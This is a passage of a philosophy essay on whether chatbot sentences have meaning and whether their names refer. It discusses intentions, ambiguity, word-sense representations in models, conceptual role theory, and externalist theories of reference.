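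Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguity. A woman called Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." English has two words spelled and pronounced "bat", one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think what Sita has said depends on which word she intended. Intentions also matter when each word is clear but the structure is not. "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" can mean that Frank used the briefcase as a weapon or that the boy was holding it.

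Hattiangadi and Schoubye change the story to test whether the situation, rather than Sita's intention, determines what she has said. Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window because she sees something there and mistakes it for the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a sports bat, so they naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment. If the situation determined what she had said, her statement would be true, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to say that it is false.

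In another variant, Sita is sure that one kind of bat or the other is stuck in the window but can't tell which. It would be odd for her to say flatly, "A bat is stuck in the window." Or she might have overheard the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant. If she reports that someone said a bat is stuck in the window, the meaning of her report depends on that speaker's intention.

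Pronouns raise a similar problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," most readers assume that Maya was wearing the glasses, but readers who know that Sita can't see far without her red glasses may assume that Sita was. The meaning of "tall" depends on a comparison. Suppose Sita babysits Malik, who is five years old and 130 cm tall, and she says, "Malik is quite tall." Her sentence is true if she is comparing him with other five-year-olds, whose average height is 102 to 109 cm (a figure that Hattiangadi and Schoubye got from ChatGPT), but false if she is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that only the speaker's intention can select one reading in such cases, so if a chatbot has no intentions, there is no fact about what its sentence means.

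These examples don't show that chatbot sentences are meaningless, because a sentence with two possible readings and nothing to decide between them is only ambiguous. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also make an exception for outputs in which "tall" gets its meaning from the user's prompt. Chatbots nearly always respond to prompts, so this exception could cover much of what they produce.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore need a more general argument, one that also applies to "Madrid is the capital of Spain". They point out that written words are only marks, and that the same marks could belong to infinitely many languages. Conventions give the marks their meanings in English, but conventions are arbitrary and differ from place to place. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada, but in Britain it may be about a car's storage space. So something must connect a particular use of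 the words with a particular set of conventions. They think this takes a speaker who intends to express something and has some idea of what the words mean and how other people will take them. The intention isn't enough by itself. Sita can't use "boot" to tell Canadians about a car's storage space if they have no way of guessing what she means.

Even if Sita's intention determines whether her sentence is in British or Canadian English, something else might determine what a chatbot's words mean. A chatbot's use of "Madrid" derives from texts in which people used that name for the city, and this history might be enough to connect the word with the city. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this reply because they think that borrowing a word from other people also requires an intention.

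### Intentions that a speaker could not report

This may seem to demand too much even of people. Few of us could state the conventions we follow, and a child can use "bat" correctly without knowing what a convention is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree, and therefore distinguish explicit from implicit attitudes. An explicit belief is a thought made up of concepts, which the person could put into words. An implicit belief stores information that shows in her behaviour, though she may be unable to put it into words. Sita has one concept of the animal and another of the equipment, and part of her understanding of English is how these concepts correspond to words.

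An implicit intention is a link from an internal representation to behaviour. If Sita's thought about the animal leads her to say, "A bat is stuck in the window," she implicitly intends to talk about the animal. She doesn't have to think about English or about her own intention.

This requirement is much weaker than Grice's, since the speaker needs no aims about what a hearer will recognise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only that the right internal representation cause the right words. That is close to the functional conception of agency, so evidence about a language model's internals could bear on whether it has such intentions.

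### Do language models have implicit intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that chatbot sentences have no meaning, mainly because of how developers build and train the models. One reason is how developers split text into tokens. A common method, byte pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together, so English text is likely to produce a token for "ea" but not for "aa". Because the merges depend on frequency and not meaning, tokens don't always match words or meaningful parts of words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the model loses even the information about which units have meaning.

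But a system can sometimes recover information that its input does not mark. As Stone and Stojnić point out, speech has no clear gaps between words either. "I want a racket" can sound just like "I want to rack it", and listeners have to work out where each word begins and ends. Whether a language model does something similar depends on what happens to the tokens inside the network.

For the bat example, the most important reason is that each token has only one embedding, or vector, so the vector for "bat" is the same whether the text is about caves or cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore argue that even if this vector caused a model to produce the word, it couldn't make the word refer to the animal rather than the equipment.

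This is true only of the starting vector. Attention changes it from layer to layer, so "bat" can have very different vectors in the two texts. Stone and Stojnić explain how training produces such differences for "racket". A network predicts better if its vectors for some uses of the word make "tennis" and "serve" more likely, and its vectors for other uses make "din" and "banging" more likely, so training gradually pushes the two groups apart.

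*RAW-C* (2021) measured this separation in two early language models, ELMo and BERT, and reported that an ambiguous word's vectors were closer together when two sentences used it in the same sense than when they used it in different senses. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, found that attention and a model's deeper layers help to distinguish the senses.

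Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, also tested whether the differences affect what a model predicts. They used GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, which range from 117 million to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model pairs of sentences that used one word in two senses. At every layer, they then measured the cosine distance between the word's two vectors, h₁ and h₂:

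d = 1 − (h₁ · h₂) / (‖h₁‖ ‖h₂‖)

The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. In Qwen, the median distance for words with unrelated meanings was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle layers and 0.42 in the late layers. The vectors partly converged again in the late layers, but the predictions based on them kept diverging.

A word's vector might also change just because the word moves within the sentence. To check this, Scott and colleagues compared sentences such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers, the median distance was 0.22 for such pairs and 0.55 for words with two unrelated meanings.

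They then swapped vectors between sentences. For example, "He wore a dark business suit" and "The lawyer filed a civil suit" have "suit" in the same position. Scott and colleagues took its vector from one sentence, inserted it into the other and let the network finish the calculation. They then counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence the vector came from. For words with unrelated meanings, the average was 23% to 34% after swaps in the early layers, 66% to 79% in the middle layers, and at least 95% in the late layers.

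Swaps in the middle layers provide better evidence than swaps in the late layers. A network calculates the next token from the final vector of the latest token, so after a late swap, little besides the inserted vector could affect the prediction. After a middle-layer swap, the remaining layers could still use information from the rest of the original sentence, but the predictions mostly followed the inserted vector.

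The experiment does not show how often models distinguish the senses of a word, because Scott and colleagues used only pairs for which a model's predictions already differed clearly. "Bat" was one of their candidate words, but it did not pass their checks for any of the three models.

These models also read from left to right, so only the text before an ambiguous word can affect its vector. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly and the model begins its answer with "Yes, a bat", the question already provides enough information to separate the senses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that even here there is no fact about what "bat" means, but the word's single starting vector cannot be the reason. Their argument is stronger when a model opens a story with "A bat is stuck in the window." Nothing before "bat" favours either sense, so the model's internal state may be as ambiguous as the sentence.

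Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that, because training rewards predicting tokens, any implicit beliefs a model has are about correlations between tokens, and its only implicit intention is to predict the next one. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that networks of the same kind can learn from images, proteins or brain scans, so a network cannot distinguish vectors that encode English from vectors that encode the brain activity of a fish. That is true of an untrained network, but training on English produces different weights from training on brain scans, so one has to examine the trained network.

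They also compare a model with Sita answering somebody who asks the way from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. She understands the question, remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street and that this station is near the university, and says so because she wants to answer. A model, they say, has no memories of trains or places, only of sequences of tokens. But the dispute is about whether a model has anything that works like Sita's memories, and researchers can investigate that by experimenting on its internal states.

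Their last reason is random sampling. Sita could give the same directions in several ways, whereas a model may choose between tokens that lead to incompatible answers. How much this matters depends on the probabilities. If zᵢ is the network's score for token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is:

P(tokenᵢ) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a model completing "The capital of Spain is" scores "Madrid" 3 points higher than "Barcelona". At a temperature of 1, "Madrid" is about 20 times as likely as "Barcelona". At 0.7, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention as a setting that works well, it is about 73 times as likely. The internal state that produced these scores explains the answer "Madrid" quite well, just as a person's knowledge explains her answer even if she occasionally misspeaks. If the scores are almost equal, the answer depends much more on chance, and it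 is less plausible that the model implicitly intended it. Random sampling therefore counts against implicit intentions behind some outputs but not all.

### A different premise

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons do not show that language models lack implicit intentions, but the evidence about word senses doesn't show that models have them, either. Sita's two concepts are about different things in the world, but a model's two states for "suit" may only track two patterns in text, with the word near "wore" in one and near "lawyer" in the other.

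Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar point by imagining a language called English*, which has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If speakers of English* produced the same texts as English speakers, a model trained on those texts would have the same weights as one trained on English. Nothing inside the model would show which language it had learned.

This suggests that a better premise for their argument is that models lack implicit intentions because nothing makes their internal states about anything except text. Evidence that a model separates the senses of a word doesn't refute this premise, but the examples of ambiguity don't support it either. The dispute is again about what the octopus could learn.

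It is also hard to see how speakers of English* could produce the same texts. People mention bats and caves together because bats live in caves. If "bat" were the word for a kind of soup, people would use it in different sentences, unless the meanings of many other words changed to match. And if a word's history helps determine what it refers to, two models with identical weights could still produce words with different meanings.

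Stone and Stojnić reject the claim that meaning requires intentions. One of their arguments is about slips of the tongue. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She has said something false and loses the point, although she never intended to talk about rats. According to psychologists' models of speech, preparing to speak activates several related words, and sometimes the wrong one is selected. Stone and Stojnić hold that the speaker has produced the word that was selected, whatever she intended. This also explains the case of Sita, who mistakes a sports bat for an animal. Because she believes she is looking at an animal, the word for the animal is selected, and her sentence is false.

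Slips are a problem even if meaning requires only an implicit intention. The contestant spoke because of a thought about cats, but her sentence is about rats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the activation of "rats" counts as an implicit intention, but then a model's selection of one sense of "suit" might count as one too. A better reply would be that the contestant at least intends to speak English, and that this general intention gives her words their English meanings. Stone and Stojnić deny that words need even this general intention to have meaning. They compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose outputs are chess moves even though it doesn't intend to follow the rules.

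Stone and Stojnić also think that linguistic rules, not intentions, determine what pronouns refer to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", the word "him" refers to Phil if the poke was a result of the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence compares two things that people did to him. As evidence, they use an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." It would make sense for "her" to refer to Thatcher, but readers tend to think the speaker used the wrong pronoun for Reagan. The sentence still sounds wrong if the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher.

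So a speaker cannot always make a pronoun refer to what she intends. But this doesn't settle how to read the example of Maya and the red glasses. Its second sentence could describe Maya or explain how Sita managed to see her, and something still has to determine which connection holds.

### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, offer another answer to how a model's internal states could have meaning. They argue that concepts get their meaning mainly from their relations to other concepts. A postage stamp, for example, could be made of glass, or be too small to see, or be larger than a house for posting very large parcels. Intelligent ants might use a scent instead of paper. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these possibilities, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the things it refers to cannot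 determine the concept. Roughly, a stamp is something people pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it, so the concept depends on those of payment, letters and delivery.

This view, conceptual role theory, also explains how we can think about an aphid-sized accordion, although none exists. And it explains how f = m · a can mean something to people who know how force, mass and acceleration are related but can't say what force ultimately is.

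If the theory is right, we cannot tell whether a model has meanings just by looking at its architecture, training data or objective, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye mostly do. We have to examine how its internal states are related to one another. Piantadosi and Hill think that a model can learn the right relations from text because human concepts shaped the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They cite a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues showed that a model trained on text could recover important parts of the geometry of colour, meaning how similar colours are to one another. They also cite Patel and Pavlick, who found that a few examples connecting words with the world were enough for language models to match their internal relations to the real ones.

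On this view, the octopus has part of the concept of a coconut. It doesn't know what coconuts look like, but it may know a lot about how they relate to other things. Similarly, people had a concept of water before anyone discovered that water is H₂O.

Conceptual role theory is especially plausible for logical words. On this theory, a symbol means "and" if it combines with "true" and "false" in the right way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a system can have the right pattern without meaning anything. An AND-gate, a simple electronic component, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. This is the pattern for "and", but 1 and 0 may stand for high and low voltage, or for a bright and a dim lamp. They say a model's "and" has its usual meaning only if the words on either side express propositions, and they have already argued that a model's words don't.

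One can even take the same gate to compute a different logical word, by changing which number stands for "true":

| Input A | Input B | Output | If 1 is true, the gate computes "and" | If 0 is true, the gate computes "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | false and false: false | true or true: true |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | false and true: false | true or false: true |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | true and false: false | false or true: true |
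| 1 | 1 | 1 | true and true: true | false or false: false |

A larger circuit has the same problem, because one can reverse the labels on all its gates together. The relations within a system therefore don't always determine what its states mean.

The objection is weaker against a whole language. It assumes that a model's outputs don't express propositions, which Piantadosi and Hill dispute. It is also harder to reinterpret thousands of connected concepts than one gate. Anyone who gives "stamp" a new meaning must also reinterpret "letter", "payment" and many other words while preserving all the relations between them. This may be possible in principle, but Piantadosi and Hill don't need relations between words to determine meaning on their own. They treat reference as one part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others. The relations could rule out most interpretations,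 and a few connections with the world, such as pictures with captions, could rule out more, so a chatbot that has learned from such pictures is in a better position than the octopus.

Piantadosi and Hill also distinguish two questions people may be asking when they ask whether a model has communicative intentions. The first is whether its words come from an internal representation of their meaning. Piantadosi and Hill think they do, and this is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an implicit intention. The second is whether the model plans what to achieve by producing a sentence. Piantadosi and Hill think large models probably do this in a limited, implicit way. Grice's communicative intentions are more specific than either of these, so a model could have the implicit intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a meaningful sentence requires and still not mean anything by the sentence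 in Grice's sense.

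## "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic": referring with a name learned from others

Lucy first hears of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano when she reads on an unreliable webpage that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic (roughly, that no workable set of axioms proves every truth about whole numbers). Later she tells her maths teacher, "I learned something interesting yesterday: Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic." Kurt Gödel proved it, so her claim is false, but it is still a claim about Peano. Her word "Peano" therefore refers to him, even though her only substantive belief about him is false.

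Mandelkern and Linzen first told this story about a student called Luke in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), and Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapted it. Mandelkern and Linzen compare Luke with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, true or false. If a language model produces the sentence, whether its output is more like the ants' tracks or Luke's message depends on what Luke and Lucy have that the ants lack.

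### How a name reaches someone who knows almost nothing

On an older theory, usually credited to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whatever fits the description the speaker associates with it. Lucy associates "Peano" with the description "the person who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", which fits Gödel. If the theory were right, she would have been talking about Gödel, and what she told her teacher would have been true.

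Mandelkern and Linzen argue that giving Lucy a safer description, such as "the man whose contemporaries called him Peano", would not save the theory, because that description could also be false. If contemporaries had called both men Georg Kreisel, and people had begun to use the names "Peano" and "Gödel" only later, Lucy would still be talking about Peano.

In Saul Kripke's alternative, someone first gives a person a name, as parents do with a baby, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker in a chain. Someone at the far end of such a chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman without remembering who mentioned him or being able to tell him apart from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann. Lucy's chain runs back through whoever wrote the webpage and many other people to Peano, whereas the ants aren't part of any such chain.

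Hilary Putnam argued for a similar view of words for kinds of things. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because that was the liquid each community had used it for.

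Putnam also pointed out that many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says, "This is a beech," she has said something false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. It does so partly because she defers to experts, using the word for whatever tree they use it for. These examples illustrate externalism about reference, the general view that what a word refers to depends on its history and surroundings, not only on what its user knows.

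### From the webpage to the model

Suppose a model is trained on text that includes the page Lucy read, and then produces the sentence about Peano. A sceptic may say that the model has only received strings of symbols, and symbols alone don't determine what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that these strings have histories. People wrote "Peano" in the training texts because of a chain that leads back to Peano. The model has no access to that history, but neither does Lucy, who wrongly thinks the name leads back to the discoverer of incompleteness.

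On this view, Bender and Koller's octopus may produce a word that refers to coconuts even if it has no idea what a coconut is. And if two models had identical weights, but one was trained on texts from Earth and the other on texts from Twin Earth, the word "water" would refer to different liquids in their outputs.

Mandelkern and Linzen think a model's ability to refer with "Peano" depends on whether it belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano, but they don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. Membership may require being able to draw the usual inferences, for example from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". But such inferences are connections between words, and a language model is well placed to learn those.

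They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the outside is a screen that shows him text and lets him send messages. He gradually learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" and to discuss Peano. Most people would probably accept that he refers to Peano, so isolation from the world doesn't seem to rule out reference. But Izzy has a mind and presumably wants to get out, so his case doesn't show that a system without intentions can refer.

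### An aardvark called Napoleon

Kripke thought that a causal chain was not enough. Suppose someone hears the name "Napoleon", likes it and gives it to his pet aardvark. A causal chain connects his use of the name with the emperor, but when he says that Napoleon is hungry, he is talking about the aardvark. So Kripke also required anyone who picks up a name to intend to keep its earlier reference. Lucy satisfies this condition. According to Millière and Buckner, the philosopher Gary Ostertag has objected that it is unclear whether language models can.

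Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism about reference but think that reference still requires intentions. On their account, Lucy doesn't need explicit thoughts about the author of the webpage. She acquired a concept of Peano by reading the page, and this concept explains why she later uses his name. If she called her own aardvark Peano, explaining what she says about the animal would require a second concept. They hold that a model has no such concepts, and so nothing that ties its word "Peano" to the mathematician.

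They give the same reasons as they did for "bat", and those reasons have the same weakness. A network can have different internal states for the same word in different texts. If a user writes that her aardvark Napoleon has stopped eating, a chatbot will give advice about aardvarks, and its internal state for "Napoleon" probably differs from the one it would have in a conversation about Waterloo. Someone with a functional conception of agency could count this as a rudimentary form of what Lucy has. Someone with a demanding conception would not, and would have to show that names can refer without what Lucy has or deny that the chatbot's names refer.

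### How much of an intention does a borrowed name need?

According to Mandelkern and Linzen, a speaker needs at most an implicit intention to use a name in line with its history in her community. The intention can't be to refer to whoever fits her beliefs, because Lucy's beliefs fit Gödel and she still refers to Peano. Nor can it be an explicit thought about her linguistic community, since children use names perfectly well without one. Ants lack this implicit intention and Luke has it, but Mandelkern and Linzen regard language models as a hard case. One could argue that intending anything requires consciousness, a grasp of other minds or goals of one's own, and that models lack these. They leave the matter open, but warn against setting a higher standard for models than for children.

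Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, tries to do without the intention. He assumes that language models have no mental states, at least not in the sense that people do, and asks what Kripke's condition is for. Its purpose, he thinks, is to ensure continuity between earlier and later uses of a name, which is missing in the case of the aardvark. He separates two stages:

- When someone learns a name, something must connect her future uses of it with other people's past uses. In people, an intention usually does this.
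- When she uses the name later, she need not intend anything about earlier speakers. It is enough that she does not intend to use the name differently.

A system without intentions automatically meets the requirement on later use. Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention required for learning, because developers build models to use words as they are used in the training texts. He extends the argument from names to words such as "water", "gold" and "money", which people can also introduce with examples and then pass on.

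Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts that models use words exactly as people do. Some writers of the training texts were describing a beach ball in front of them, or apologising to someone, and a model may be unable to do either. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that his own claim was only about continuing the practice of using a name for a certain thing. People can break with such a practice, whereas developers design models to continue it. Someone who couldn't apologise or give warnings could still refer to people by name.

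This answers Green's examples, but Koch makes the design sound more rigid than it is. If a user asks for a story in which Napoleon is an aardvark, a chatbot will use the name for the aardvark instead of the emperor. Koch could say that the user broke with the old practice and that the chatbot is continuing her new one. He allows that a chatbot might pick up a name from a user's message, though normally only for that conversation. But then the design has to ensure that the chatbot continues the right practice, not just the one most common in training.

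Green prefers a different argument, based on J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, an utterance that is sensitive to the grammar of its words. Someone who knows how Swahili sentences work could say "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means "the dog barks". She would still have used Swahili words with their ordinary meanings, whereas dust that settled in the shape of those letters would contain no words. Since language models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they too produce real words. His argument also applies to "and" and "every", which nobody could have introduced by pointing at an example.

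Koch objects that a phatic act requires an intention to speak the language. A cough that sounds just like "go" is not the word "go", even if the person coughing speaks English. But this example doesn't refute Green's view. He can exclude the cough without mentioning intentions, because grammar had no influence on it.

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication. He thinks that its outputs can still be meaningful, and true or false, because of what its designers intended. Stone and Stojnić's objection to derived meaning is relevant here, since no engineer chose the words about Peano to express a particular piece of information. But a general intention that the system use names as people do might be enough to give a name its reference, even if that intention can't explain why the system produced one sentence and not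 another.

Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, goes further than Koch. Millière and Buckner describe her account of borrowed reference as removing the intention requirement entirely. She appeals to involuntary reference and to children's command of language, and argues that mechanical repetition can pass on a name's reference. This is plausible in simple cases. If Lucy muttered "Peano" in her sleep, she would arguably have used his name without intending anything. The aardvark need not be a counterexample, because its owner didn't just repeat a name but gave it to something new, and an intention to do that can break a chain of reference even if the chain can continue without one.

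Hattiangadi and Schoubye concede that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, even though a photocopier has no intentions, because copying preserves the meaning of the original. They add that a language model is not a photocopier, and many of its sentences are indeed new. But the concession still helps Pepp, because the names in those sentences are usually already in use.

In her talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguished two kinds of meaning. Words get one from their producer's beliefs and intentions, and the other from the language itself. She held that human language has both kinds, and that a model's output has only the second.

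### Causes, communities and naming practices

In their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever explain reference by causes instead of intentions. They draw on Gareth Evans, who thought that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a speaker associates with it, even if that information is false. If most of what someone believes about Peano came, in more or less distorted form, from facts about Peano, she refers to him when she uses the name. Evans had beliefs in mind, but Cappelen and Dever want a principle that doesn't depend on human psychology. They propose that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training.

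Lucy is an awkward case for this approach. Her one piece of information may have started as a true report about Gödel that somebody attached the wrong name to. Its main source would then be Gödel, and her "Peano" might refer to him. A model that has learned from thousands of texts about Peano is less exposed to this problem, since one bad webpage won't change where most of its information came from.

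Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a system has to encode information before it can have any, and that models can't do this. Koch suggests that the encoded information could be data about which words tend to surround the name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object more generally that most effects do not represent their causes. A footprint, for example, doesn't refer to a foot. Cappelen and Dever therefore need to explain what makes a state of the network a representation, perhaps by looking at how the network uses it.

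Other externalists rely on the community. Emma Borg, as Millière and Buckner explain, holds that a model's words get their public meanings through deference to the people who speak the language. But she thinks the model still lacks the "original intentionality" that agency and conscious understanding require. Deference in this sense must consist in the way the model's words depend on other people's, rather than in an attitude of respect for experts, like that of the person who can't recognise a beech.

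Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks that many people in this debate have mistakenly tested models' states against theories of how thoughts get their content, when the question is about words. Words belong to a language that already exists, so someone can use them meaningfully without being an original source of meaning. Grindrod applies two theories of linguistic meaning and finds that models satisfy both.

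One theory comes from Evans's later work on naming practices. Some people, the producers, know the bearer of a name personally and keep the practice connected with him. The producers for "Peano" were his family, friends and colleagues. Everyone else, including Lucy, just uses the practice. Grindrod argues that a language model can use names meaningfully but cannot be a producer. The other theory, Ruth Millikan's, is roughly that a word's meaning depends on which effects of its past uses led people to keep using it. A model's uses continue that history whatever is going on inside it.

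### Which Muhammad?

"Peano" is an easy case because nearly everyone who uses the name is talking about the same man. Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask what happens with "Muhammad", a name with millions of bearers. They say a model has only one vector for the name, and argue that this leaves Cappelen and Dever with two bad options. If the training data contain many sources and none dominates, the name refers to nobody. If a famous boxer dominates, the name always refers to him, even when the model is giving a different Muhammad his credit score.

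As with "bat", the network starts from a single vector that the surrounding text can change. This is only a partial answer, because a network can't have stored a separate state for each of millions of people, and it may never have encountered any text about this particular customer.

A chatbot doesn't need to have met a person to refer to him by name. Suppose a bank clerk reads a customer's name off her screen and says, "Muhammad, your credit score is 710." She has never met him and may know far more about Muhammad Ali, but she is talking about the customer because she got the name from his record. If a chatbot's prompt includes the same record, its use of "Muhammad" can come from the record in the same way.

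Cappelen and Dever's principle gives the wrong result here because it counts only information from training. They could repair it by including the prompt and by letting a system keep separate sets of information for people with the same name. The customer would then be the dominant source of the information about the credit score.

Mandelkern and Linzen's lightweight intention is also insufficient. The community uses "Muhammad" for everyone with that name, so an intention to follow the community doesn't determine which of them the speaker refers to. The speaker must intend to use the name as it is used in this record. This supports Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point that a general intention to conform is often not enough. Koch's account still works if a model's design connects its names with the prompt as well as with the training texts, which attention makes possible. Pepp's account handles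 the example most easily, because the chatbot's copying of the name from the record is a causal fact that doesn't depend on intention.

Borg's appeal to the community explains why "Muhammad" is a name, but something else must connect this use of it with this man. Grindrod similarly needs a way to tell which of many naming practices a use belongs to. Both could point to the record to fill this gap.

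| Account | What passes the reference on | What it requires of the system | Does it select the right Muhammad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | A name's history and perhaps an implicit intention | Possibly an intention to conform | Only with a more specific intention |
| Koch | A design that continues earlier uses | No mental states | Yes, if the design covers the prompt |
| Pepp | Repetition | No intention | Yes, if the name comes from the record |
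| Cappelen and Dever | The main causal source of the information | Information from training | Not without a repair |
| Borg | Deference to the community | No original intentionality | Only with help from the prompt |
| Grindrod | An existing practice or a word's function | Use of the name, but not as a producer | Only with help from the prompt |

Green considers a model whose training texts use "Aristotle" both for the philosopher and for the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. The name is likely to refer to the philosopher in a sentence about the four causes, and to the magnate in a sentence about Jackie Onassis. If a sentence favours neither man, there may be no fact about which one the name refers to. Green doesn't regard this as a special problem for models, because people also say ambiguous things without noticing. Mandelkern and Linzen similarly accept that models, which learn from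 many communities at once, may refer less determinately than people do.

It is harder to say whom a name refers to when a chatbot mixes up two people. Suppose it writes a short biography that gives one Muhammad's birthplace and another's career. Cappelen and Dever could count the facts that come from each man and choose the main source. On Pepp's account, the answer depends on which earlier uses the name came from, and there may be no single answer. The same difficulty arises when people confuse two acquaintances with the same name, so it is a reason to accept some indeterminacy but not to deny that the model's other names refer.

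### A reference without a speaker

Philosophers distinguish speaker reference, what a speaker refers to, from semantic reference, what her words refer to. The two differed when Dr. X meant Mary but his words referred to Jane. The externalist arguments about Peano concern semantic reference, as Koch says explicitly. He sees two possibilities for language models. Either their words refer although the models themselves do not, or a model always refers to whatever its words refer to. He has some sympathy with the latter view but doesn't argue for it. If a model has no mental states, though, it is hard to see how saying that the model refers adds anything to saying that its words do.

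When Lucy uses a name that refers to Peano, she also wants her teacher to believe something about him, and she expects the teacher to recognise this. Grice required these intentions for speaker meaning, and no chain of earlier uses of the name can supply them. A person with a demanding conception of agency can therefore accept that a chatbot's "Peano" refers to Peano while denying that the chatbot means anything by it.

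Even so, if "Peano" refers to Peano in the chatbot's output, and the other words have their ordinary meanings, the sentence is a falsehood about a real person. But inherited reference can't explain how a name that a chatbot has just invented refers to anything, because that name has no earlier uses from which to inherit a reference.

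## Names that a chatbot invents: reasons to credit it with intentions

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) take invented names as some evidence that chatbots have beliefs, desires and intentions. But they begin by defending the opposite view, because most of what a chatbot writes can be meaningful even if it has no intentions.

### A library that produces new sentences

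The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a "cultural technology", like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people already know. Lederman and Mahowald's version of this idea, bibliotechnism, adds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If this is right, a model's text can have only derived meaning, as a photocopy does. The word "Shakespeare" in a printed biography refers to the poet because the biographer used it to refer to him. It would still refer to him in a copy made by accident, for example if a loose page blew into a faulty photocopier.

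Models also produce sentences that nobody has written before. To explain how these could inherit a meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with much simpler programs. One picks single words at random from its training text. Each word is a copy, so "Shakespeare" still refers to the poet. But if the program produces "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words came together by accident.

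A bigram model does slightly better, since it chooses each word by looking at the previous one:

P(Shakespeare wrote plays) = P(Shakespeare) × P(wrote | Shakespeare) × P(plays | wrote)

Here "plays" depends on "Shakespeare" only through "wrote". Lederman and Mahowald doubt that this is enough to give longer sentences a meaning, though they consider it a borderline case. They then describe a program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names from its training text. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, so it must mean something, even if nobody has thought it before. The program preserves the structure of the original sentence, which keeps the new one coherent.

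A language model has no original sentence to work from, so it must pick up something more general from its training text. Lederman and Mahowald suggest intelligibility, meaning that someone could understand the words by following the conventions of English. Grammar isn't enough, because "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. As a rough test of whether models are sensitive to intelligibility, Lederman and Mahowald consider how a model's output would change if its training text were different. Models trained on intelligible text mostly produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish.

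This is a reply to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point that a model is not a photocopier, but it doesn't answer their question about ambiguity. "A bat is stuck in the window" is intelligible in two ways, and a general sensitivity to intelligibility doesn't determine which one is meant.

### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and use it to tell them facts about the person. They told it never to reveal who the person was, because they wanted to guess. ChatGPT described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century and wrote a famous pamphlet criticising the French monarchy and defending the third estate. Starlight also had a part in the Committee of Public Safety, the body that directed the Terror, grew more and more paranoid, and died by execution in the Thermidorian Reaction.

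The name plausibly refers to Maximilien Robespierre, although probably no one in the training text had called him that. Lederman and Mahowald did not check the training text, but they suggest that researchers could make this check with models trained on a controlled collection of texts.

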